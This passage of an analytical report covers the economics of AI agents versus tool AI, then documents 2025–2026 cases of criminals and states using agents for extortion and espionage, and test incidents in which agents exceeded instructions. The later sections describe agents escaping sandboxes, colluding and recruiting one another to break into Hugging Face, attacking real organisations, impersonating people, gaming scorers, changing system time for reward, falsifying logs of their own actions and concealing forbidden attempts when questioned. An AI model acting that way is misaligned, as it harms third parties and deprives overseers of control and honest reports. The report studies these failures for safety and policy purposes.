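He also assumes that developers have made agents safe. No agent in the model exceeds its instructions, helps a criminal or has to be switched off, so the extra output is the benefit of agents before subtracting the harm they do. Agents in the model are perfect substitutes for human labour, so an economy with enough of them could lose all its nurses, electricians and judges without losing output. If some work still needs people, they become the bottleneck again and growth is slower, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. Sytsma cites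 studies in which today's AI complements workers instead of replacing them. His model has no unemployment, political resistance or explicit limit on electricity.

While these assumptions favour Agent World, another makes Tool World look poorer than it would be. Tools in the model help only researchers, so output doesn't change if a chatbot helps a lawyer draft contracts twice as fast. If tools made every worker 20% more productive by 2045, output in Sytsma's production function would rise by about 13% with the same capital. His tools add only 3% by then.

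### The value of safety that would justify the loss

Sytsma then calculates how much Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for its lower output until 2045. The answer ranges from 1.2 times the economy's 2025 output for a very risk-averse planner to 2.8 times for a slightly risk-averse one.

These amounts are small given that the economy ends up at most a third of the size it could have been. One reason is that he discounts the future at 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts as 21 cents today, and most of the gap between the two worlds opens late. Another is that much of Agent World's average advantage comes from a few simulations with very large gains, and a cautious planner gives them little weight. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, safety would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times current output.

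Jones values a life at $10 million. American output is roughly $90,000 per person, so the lives of all Americans are worth about 110 times the country's yearly output. A cost of 1.2 to 2.8 times yearly output is therefore equivalent to a 1.1% to 2.5% chance that everybody dies. Giving up agents until 2045 would be worth the cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than that, even without counting people not yet born. This is close to Jones's limits of 1.9% and 4.9%, although his model is quite different.

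Ordinary crime and accidents would justify giving up agents only if they caused losses of at least about 12% of 2025's output every year, which is 1.2 times yearly output spread over 20 years at the same discount rate. Fraud and cyberattacks that cost much less than this can justify safeguards or restrictions on particular uses, but not a general ban, so the case for a ban depends almost entirely on the risk of catastrophes.

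Sytsma also estimates the benefit of developing self-multiplying agents one year earlier, with a median of 60% of a year's output, or about $1.4 trillion for each month in the United States. This seems too high because he moves the whole path of output forward by a year, which counts growth that would have happened anyway. By the same method, an economy with no AI, growing by 1.8% a year, would appear to gain almost 20% of a year's output. Even after subtracting that amount, delay would be expensive.

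### Stopping short of full autonomy

In 2025 several AI researchers proposed ways to keep much of the benefit of AI while giving up some or all of its autonomy. The proposals differ considerably in what they rule out.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants developers to build controllable Tool AI instead of AGI. According to Sytsma's summary, he thinks tools could bring transformative advances in health care, climate and development without the existential risk. His view is close to Karnofsky's in 2011, but Karnofsky thought people would probably build tools by default, whereas Tegmark argues that they should choose to.

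In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, argue that the risk to people rises as users hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy runs from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that can write and run its own code beyond any constraints set in advance. They oppose only this last kind of agent. Their position would still allow an agent to repair a shop's website within fixed permissions, with a person approving the result.

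Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would develop theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

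Scientist AI could speed up research and supervise agents. As a supervisor, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. In that role it is more a safeguard for agents than an alternative to them. As a source of advice, it has the weakness that Tallinn pointed out in 2011, which is that a short program could turn it into an agent.

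Sytsma concludes that partial adoption of agents may bring only a fraction of the gains, so compromises of this kind may lose most of the benefit. He groups his simulations by the share of researchers who are agents. Where the share is below 25%, Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World. Where it is 90% or more, the gap in annual growth in 2045 is much larger, although different passages of his report give it as more than 15, 25 or 30 percentage points.

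This conclusion goes beyond what the simulations can support. Sytsma compared different simulated economies rather than limiting the number of agents in one. The simulations that end with few agents are mostly ones in which agents need a lot of hardware or society buys little of it, so growth would be disappointing under any policy. Agents' share of researchers is also a misleading scale. At 10% there is one agent for every nine human researchers, at 50% one for each, at 90% nine for each, and at 99% 99 for each. Moving from 50% to 90% adds about nine times as many agents per person as moving from 10% to 50%, so it is unsurprising that growth rises much more.

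The important assumption for Scientist AI is that tools can never double a researcher's output. If Scientist AI multiplied research effort by ten, technology in Sytsma's equation would at first improve by about 9% a year instead of 0.9%, then slow as ideas became harder to find. Experiments that take months might keep the increase well below tenfold, but they would slow an agent down too.

The model includes tools that do no work of their own and agents that need no human involvement, but not the intermediate case that Mitchell's proposal requires. The table applies Sytsma's production function to a case in which every worker leaves their present job to supervise agents, each doing as much work as one person. If reviewing a job properly takes a tenth of the time needed to do it, one person can supervise ten agents. The calculation holds capital and technology constant.

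| Time to review a job, compared with doing it | Agents per supervisor | Output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 20 |

With ten agents per supervisor, the increase is already larger than the 3.55-fold difference between Agent World and Tool World, though buying the hardware would take years. In research, ten agents per person would give agents a 91% share, which is in Sytsma's fastest-growing group. However, supervision would limit the number of agents. Growiec and Prettner argue that once every worker was supervising as many as possible, growth would again depend on the human population, new ideas and quicker ways to review.

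The cost of keeping people in the loop therefore depends mostly on how long a proper review takes. An OpenAI researcher running sixteen agents at once can spend half an hour of an eight-hour day on each. That may be enough time to review a day's work if it comes with good tests, but probably not to read everything the agent did.

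## Criminals and states take up agents, 2025–2026

By the summer of 2025 a criminal was using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that criminals would use AI in this way, to attack more victims than one person could otherwise manage.

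The criminal gave the agent some preferred methods but left many decisions to it. Claude Code broke into networks, chose which files to copy, used stolen financial records to work out how much each victim could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and 17 payments of $75,000 would have brought in nearly $1.3 million. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid or what the agent cost to run. It concluded that one person using AI can have the impact of a whole criminal team.

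The same report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies, earning money for their government. Workers in this scheme used to need extensive technical training, but the ones Anthropic found apparently couldn't do basic programming or write a professional message without help. A chatbot is enough for this kind of fraud because a person still holds the job and passes on the answers, so the AI doesn't need to act on its own.

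### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a larger operation by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

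Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to keep. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving it permission to continue. If each break-in needed ten minutes of attention for every two hours of the agent's work, one person could supervise twelve at once. The spies were acting in the role that Feng and colleagues call approver, in which the agent asks for permission only before the riskiest steps.

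Like legitimate employers of agents, the operators had to check Claude's results, because it often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic is well placed to know what its model did, but less well placed to know who directed it. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that no independent agency had yet confirmed the link to China. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the claimed link "unfounded speculation".

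Around the turn of the year, a hacker used Claude to attack several Mexican government agencies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company that investigated the breach, said the hacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including tax and voter records. Some of the agencies denied a breach, so the estimate of the loss relies mainly on Gambit's account.

### More attackers in 2026

According to *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan in July 2026. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable attributes this attack and six other incidents to three actors.

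In September Anthropic published a much longer account of its own cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't representative of ordinary misuse. The table lists five of the groups that used Claude for cyberattacks.

| Attacker | Targets | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
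| Spies whose methods fit Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations, drone technology, over 300,000 identity records |
| Suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Software suppliers, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte from one victim; data on about 200 client organisations through another |
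| Chinese-speaking spies, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Students' personal data and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on hotel booking sites | Customers' keys to AI services, but not the unreleased Claude model the criminal wanted |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including parties, media and think tanks | Access to at least 14, and about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

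In some of these operations, agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. In one, ShinyHunters' agents did nearly all the work of stealing access to more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours. The Russian-speaking spies used agents to check whether security products could detect their malicious programs and to rebuild the ones that were detectable. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

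Anthropic found that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique. Most began with familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and outdated software. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic therefore assesses autonomy and harm separately. Autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but the damage also depends on whose system the attacker enters and what is in it.

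Investigators of other campaigns also found people doing essential work. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agent looked for targets and started attacks without human intervention, but the damage Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the hacker carried out by hand.

Another attacker sent hundreds of agents against users of a program that manages office printers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, found that the agents had full administrative control of their first real target, in Australia, on 31 August. GreyNoise told SC Media that agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks autonomously. But with some victims, the attacker did nothing for several days between first access and full control. Gwern's argument that people slow down a fast machine applies to criminals too, and criminals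 have the same incentive to remove the delay.

### Fifty dollars a break-in

The best figures on cost come from a campaign that began on 25 September. Raphael Satter's Reuters report *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at over 100. The hacker's instructions to them totalled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge found the operation because the hacker had left its controls open to the internet, and Fagerland watched the agents at work.

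Fagerland estimated that the AI models had cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. This is an estimate and not a confirmed bill, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* points out. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026) explains where it comes from. A task cost about $5 on average, including the failures, and about one task in ten succeeded across the groups that NorForge studied. If an attempt costs a and succeeds with probability p, attacking pays when a break-in is worth more than

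a/p = $5/0.1 = $50

A company whose agent failed nine times out of ten would have to pay someone to do those nine jobs properly, but a hacker loses only $5 on each failed attempt and moves on to another website. The $50 per successful hack does not include the hacker's own time or the cost of turning access into money.

A successful break-in took about 23 hours, so 100 of them took about 2,300 hours. A person working 40 hours a week at the same pace would have needed more than a year. The agents took three weeks, so on average between four and five of them were running around the clock on the successful attacks alone.

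Much less is known about the damage. Reuters identified some of the victims by examining the hacker's activity, but it couldn't establish how much data the hacker had taken. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign that anyone had seen sensitive information. The household appliance maker SharkNinja said the intruder had reached only a separate site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a supplier's site. Fagerland thinks the hacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems for later use, so the harm may not have happened yet. The Next Web, a technology news site, couldn't independently confirm all the intrusions.

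Two other cases that Satter mentions caused more obvious harm. In August, Gambit Security found that Russian-speaking extortionists had broken into seven organisations using Cursor, a programming tool. In September, Gambit documented an agent-driven campaign against 25 companies in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

NorForge thinks the hacker behind the $5,000 campaign combined Claude Code with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open-weight model. If so, the hacker could have continued the attacks by downloading the model's weights, even if every company hosting the model had closed the hacker's account. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes another attacker who could switch between Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, a Chinese model, without changing the rest of the system, so a ban by one developer would have done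 little to stop them.

Others use stolen access to AI services. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, the codes that let software use an AI service at the owner's expense. This also made the attacks look like the owner's activity. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that sellers on Russian- and Chinese-language markets charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens for stolen access. Tokens are the fragments of text in which developers measure a model's use.

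### Documents from Tajikistan

Like the hacker that NorForge watched, a group of spies mistakenly left a server open to the internet. CloudSEK, a security company in Singapore, found the server, which held the group's instructions to an AI agent and the agent's records. Satter, in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, reported on 11 November that the group had taken more than 2,000 documents related to national security from Tajikistan.

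The spies told the agent what they wanted. According to CloudSEK, the agent planned and carried out the attacks, took notes and wrote reports. It began looking for a way in around mid-August and entered the government's electronic document system about two weeks later. It then wrote a program to download and organise the files.

CloudSEK attributes the theft to Silent Lynx, a group that other researchers had already linked to Kazakhstan. The spies spoke Russian, worked Kazakh business hours and often connected through a home internet service in Kazakhstan. These details are reasonable evidence that they were in Kazakhstan, but weaker evidence of whom they worked for. Mediafax's *Hackerii au folosit AI pentru a fura peste 2.000 de documente* notes that nothing so far indicates the Kazakh authorities directed the operation. Neither government had responded to Reuters when it published its report.

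### The Binance theft

On 29 October thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It was probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The sister of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, called the accusation a "grave political provocation", according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site.

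The thieves spent months deceiving Binance's staff. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* reports that an engineer went through several rounds of interviews for an invented job and then installed malware on a company computer. On 20 October the thieves used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of the computers of two more engineers. From there they reached the system that authorises payments.

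Unlike in the other cases, the thieves didn't need to obtain an agent or get past a developer's safeguards, because Binance had already installed an AI tool inside its own network. The tool might have done part of the break-in for them if it could run commands on other computers, or told them where to find what they needed if it only answered questions. Binance's report refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", but neither Help Net Security nor The Block, which both describe the report in detail, says what the tool could do or whether it acted without a person's approval. It is therefore unclear whether the thieves misused an agent or Tool AI. Narrow permissions would have limited the damage in either case.

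Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion and promised to cover its customers' losses. Its findings are preliminary and await an independent review. The company also reported stopping 57 other suspected North Korean attacks during 2026. If that count is right, it blocked 98% of the attacks but lost billions in the one that succeeded.

### How much the record leaves out

Most of these accounts come from AI developers, who can see what people ask their own models to do, or from security companies that found a careless attacker's server. An attacker who was careful and ran an open-weight model on private computers would probably not appear in either. The accounts therefore show that such attacks happen, but not how common they are. Security companies also stand to gain from public alarm because they sell protection.

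Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. The figure gives some idea of the volume of misuse, but it is not a count of attacks or attackers, because an account may belong to a curious student or to one of several people in a gang.

Google's researchers counted more than 20 zero-day flaws exploited in August 2026, according to SlashGear, compared with an average of eight a month at the same time a year earlier. A zero-day flaw is one that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. The increase fits the prediction that agents would find flaws faster. But a single month can be unusual, and the total doesn't show how many of the flaws an AI found. Defenders' better tools can also reveal attacks that would once have gone unnoticed.

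### What better models would add

The recorded attackers mostly used models weaker than the best available. In the cases it published in September, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one case of illicit copying. Tests give a better idea than these cases of what attackers could do with stronger models.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* compares agents with chatbots on security puzzles. People without a background in security couldn't solve certain puzzles in eight hours with the best chatbots of August 2025. With Claude Code, people with no expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour, provided they can install the program. The models also improved in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that novices can already attack many unpatched systems, or will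 be able to very soon.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in 6 of 10 in a later test. If every step were equally hard and no error could be repaired, Mythos Preview's two results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step. With only ten runs per test, some of the difference may be luck.

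Such results are even more useful to an attacker who can try again. At a success rate of 30%, nine independent attempts give about a 96% chance of at least one success. At 60%, four attempts give about 97%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a failed one may alert the victim and the same obstacle may stop every run. AISI's simulation also had no staff watching the network and trying to stop the intruder. AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks models can finish has been doubling within months.

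The results so far are different in biology. In a trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with the help of AI models and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the work, compared with 6.6% (about five) of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the success rate.

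The trial also used models from 2025. Such a result can go out of date quickly, as RAND's security puzzles show. A test of novices on those puzzles in August 2025 would also have suggested that AI didn't help them. But an agent can solve a security puzzle by itself, whereas a novice still has to do laboratory work by hand, even with better instructions. Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that 2025 models did not make novices competent in a laboratory, but weak evidence about models from late 2026.

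Some people have tried to get this kind of help. According to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO, Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, and it strengthened the safeguards in its latest models. The attempts show demand, but not that the answers would have been enough to make a weapon.

### Skill, labour and accomplices

Under Brundage and colleagues' argument, an agent could replace three things, and the evidence is strongest for labour. One activist attacked 42 organisations, and the hacker with the $5,000 budget attacked more than 1,200 websites. The number of attempts per attacker, a term in the expected-attacks formula, has clearly risen.

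More labour doesn't always produce more harm, however. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but hardly any real readers responded. The propaganda that reached the most people in Anthropic's cases went out through state media, which already had an audience.

There is strong evidence that AI lets people do computer work beyond their own skill. North Korean workers kept jobs they couldn't have done alone, and RAND's novices solved puzzles that novices with chatbots had failed to solve. Some skill still matters. Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise agents into a larger operation rather than for their technical ability. Organising agents may be easier to learn than breaking into networks, and attackers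 can download ready-made software for it.

Agents have also replaced accomplices, but they create new risks for the people who use them. GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work before it would help. A Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the propagandist attributed the story to anonymous sources instead. Human accomplices can refuse too, but a company can't usually read everything they are told. Anthropic uncovered these operations partly because the attackers used its hosted models. Agents also keep detailed notes, and both NorForge and CloudSEK learned what attackers were doing from records left on open servers. An attacker with an open-weight model and a properly secured server would avoid most of these risks.

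Most of the harm in these cases came from theft, extortion, spying and propaganda, which all predate AI agents. None of the cases involved a nationwide blackout or a released pathogen. The largest loss, at Binance, depended on deceiving employees for months, and the group that the FBI blames had already stolen $1.5 billion from Bybit.

A few of the harms are newer. Attackers now steal AI accounts, both to resell them and to run further attacks. The French-speaking activist built a service that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. It ran on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site, and combined stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks, including health identifiers. Governments and companies have long been able to build such databases, but one person built this one.

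Defenders have gained from AI too. Anthropic used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the GTG-1002 investigation, and the company argues that the abilities that make the model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence. Google has launched a system that searches servers for weaknesses and repairs them before anyone exploits them. But these accounts don't show how many attacks AI has prevented, so it isn't possible to compare the two sides' gains.

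Speed currently favours the attacker in at least some cases. One ShinyHunters member went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, less time than many companies would need to notice. The agents that rebuilt the Russian-speaking spies' programs could likewise alter those programs to evade a security product soon after it began detecting them. Familiar precautions would still have helped against most of the other attacks, because the agents relied so much on stolen passwords and outdated software. A company that promptly replaces exposed passwords and installs security updates closes many of the ways in, to people and agents alike.

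## Agents that exceeded their instructions, 2026

Criminals and spies used agents to do deliberate harm in 2025 and 2026, but in 2026 other agents did damage that nobody had asked for. The first widely reported case was small. In February, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main e-mail account. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting messages anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. TechBriefly puts the loss at more than 200 e-mails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* says only that the agent tried to delete them.

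The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue suspected that her real inbox was too large for it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When the record of a long job outgrows what the model can read at once, the agent's software compresses it, and the order to wait was apparently lost in this step. If so, the weeks of good behaviour were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real inbox, because a small inbox would not have triggered compression. AutoGPT ran into the same limit in 2023, but it mostly repeated tasks and wasted its user's money. OpenClaw could act on the inbox, so a similar fault did its user more harm.

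### The Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a program through a specified weakness and retrieve secret text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure everything the models could do.

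Some of the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

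According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials for its production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset. Separately, agents took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

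The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably the intruders three days later, after an alert about strange activity on its systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI now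 uses software to monitor the reasoning its models write down as they work, and estimates that this would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts much of the blame on tasks that may have had no solution. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Instead of giving up on such tasks, the agents usually looked for ways to cheat. Training had made this more likely, because earlier versions of the research model had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with their surroundings.

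According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report emphasises a search for solutions. Many of the agents could already produce the flag by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

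The agents' reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack still took part, partly to help the others. One agent paused after reasoning that it shouldn't harm real systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A human conspirator risks being reported by the people they try to recruit, but most of these agents joined in. Such recruitment makes large deployments harder to assess. A firm that expects ten incidents in a million tasks is probably treating each agent's failure as a separate event, but agents that recruit one another can turn one failure into hundreds.

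The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could remove confidential information from their report. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the agents they studied had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, though only in what looked like small trials.

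### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations across six of them. The earliest case dated from April, about three months before Anthropic discovered it on 23 or 24 July. The two organisations that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

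In each test, Claude had to find a flag hidden on another machine in a fictional company's network. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access. The second part was false, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other about how it was set up. Three models went out onto the real internet, and they behaved quite differently there:

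- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs its reasoning eventually acknowledged that the system was real, but it didn't stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. The program was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its network. Early on, its reasoning noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
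- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company was real, it stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked and had been given a false description of their situation. It accepts that Mythos 5 should not have gone to such lengths, which included trying to raise money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic also notes that only the newest of the three models stopped on its own, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

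Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six involved one fictional company with an unlucky name, so the rate is better evidence about Anthropic's test environment than about how often Claude would do this elsewhere.

### The British tests

The UK's AISI had a similar incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs, across seven models, of a task that required breaking into a simulated network. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

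In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project and posed as several invented people to pressure one volunteer into approving the code, who refused. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases only the vigilance of individuals prevented it.

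AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. The instructions named several systems as out of bounds, according to OpenAI, but didn't explain what the agents could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed.

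Models commonly take forbidden shortcuts in these tests, even when nothing real is at stake. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested sometimes took actions that were out of scope or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, their answers often didn't disclose these attempts.

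In September AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra on a more serious violation, a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra carried out such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and all the targets were simulated.

The increase may reflect Astra's greater ability to complete an attack rather than a greater inclination to break rules. The results would have been the same if both models had attempted the attack in 30% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. OpenAI reports that in realistic office and browsing tests Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. Both findings could be right, and a company would still have reason to worry about an agent that breaks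 rules less often but nearly always succeeds when it does.

### Were these just bad tests?

There are good reasons not to be too alarmed. Apart from Yue's e-mails, these incidents happened in tests where agents had instructions to hack something. The usual filters were off, and the set-up often contained a mistake. Anthropic's models received false information about where they were, OpenAI's agents had tasks that may have been impossible, and AISI's agents had an open connection to the internet. The known damage was also small compared with the Binance theft.

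Investigators also did not find agents pursuing a grand aim of their own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the break-in, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The term fits because genies in stories grant wishes in ways the wisher would never have chosen.

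In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. OpenAI also found that another of its ordinary safeguards, a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but these findings suggest that the test results greatly overstate the danger to a typical customer.

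OpenAI's technical report describes two agents that turned to hacking during training tasks that had nothing to do with it. The claim that agents did these things because the tests asked for hacking is therefore the weakest part of this case. On 8 May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible. After trying for a long time, the agent attacked an internal server to try to get online, and failed. The other agent had to publish a post on a test copy of a social media site and make it show a particular time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent took full control of the computer and changed the time, and it earned a reward for doing so.

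Many office tasks involve similar obstacles, such as missing files, expired passwords, and requests that the software can't fulfill. Customers pay for agents that get past them, and METR attributed much of the growth in time horizons to models' ability to adapt when something goes wrong. An agent that stopped at the first obstacle would be safe but have little economic value. OpenAI wrote that "persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment." It found that agents were more likely to join the message board when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason.

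More capable agents have more ways to get round an obstacle. In 2023 AutoGPT would have got stuck on the spreadsheet. The agents of July 2026 were just as persistent, but they could find unknown flaws in the software around them, and they broke into another company's servers to finish the task. The customer may not find out that an agent stole the missing file, because the finished spreadsheet looks the same as if the agent had asked for it.

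### Drafting without deleting

Yue had told her agent what not to do but had given it access that let it do those things anyway. In spring 2026 the American agencies CISA and the NSA, together with partner agencies, issued guidance on agentic AI favouring narrow permissions. After the break-in, OpenAI also concluded that least privilege remains vital. Under this approach, an e-mail agent could read messages and write drafts but not send or delete anything. The mail service would enforce the limit even if the agent lost track of its instructions.

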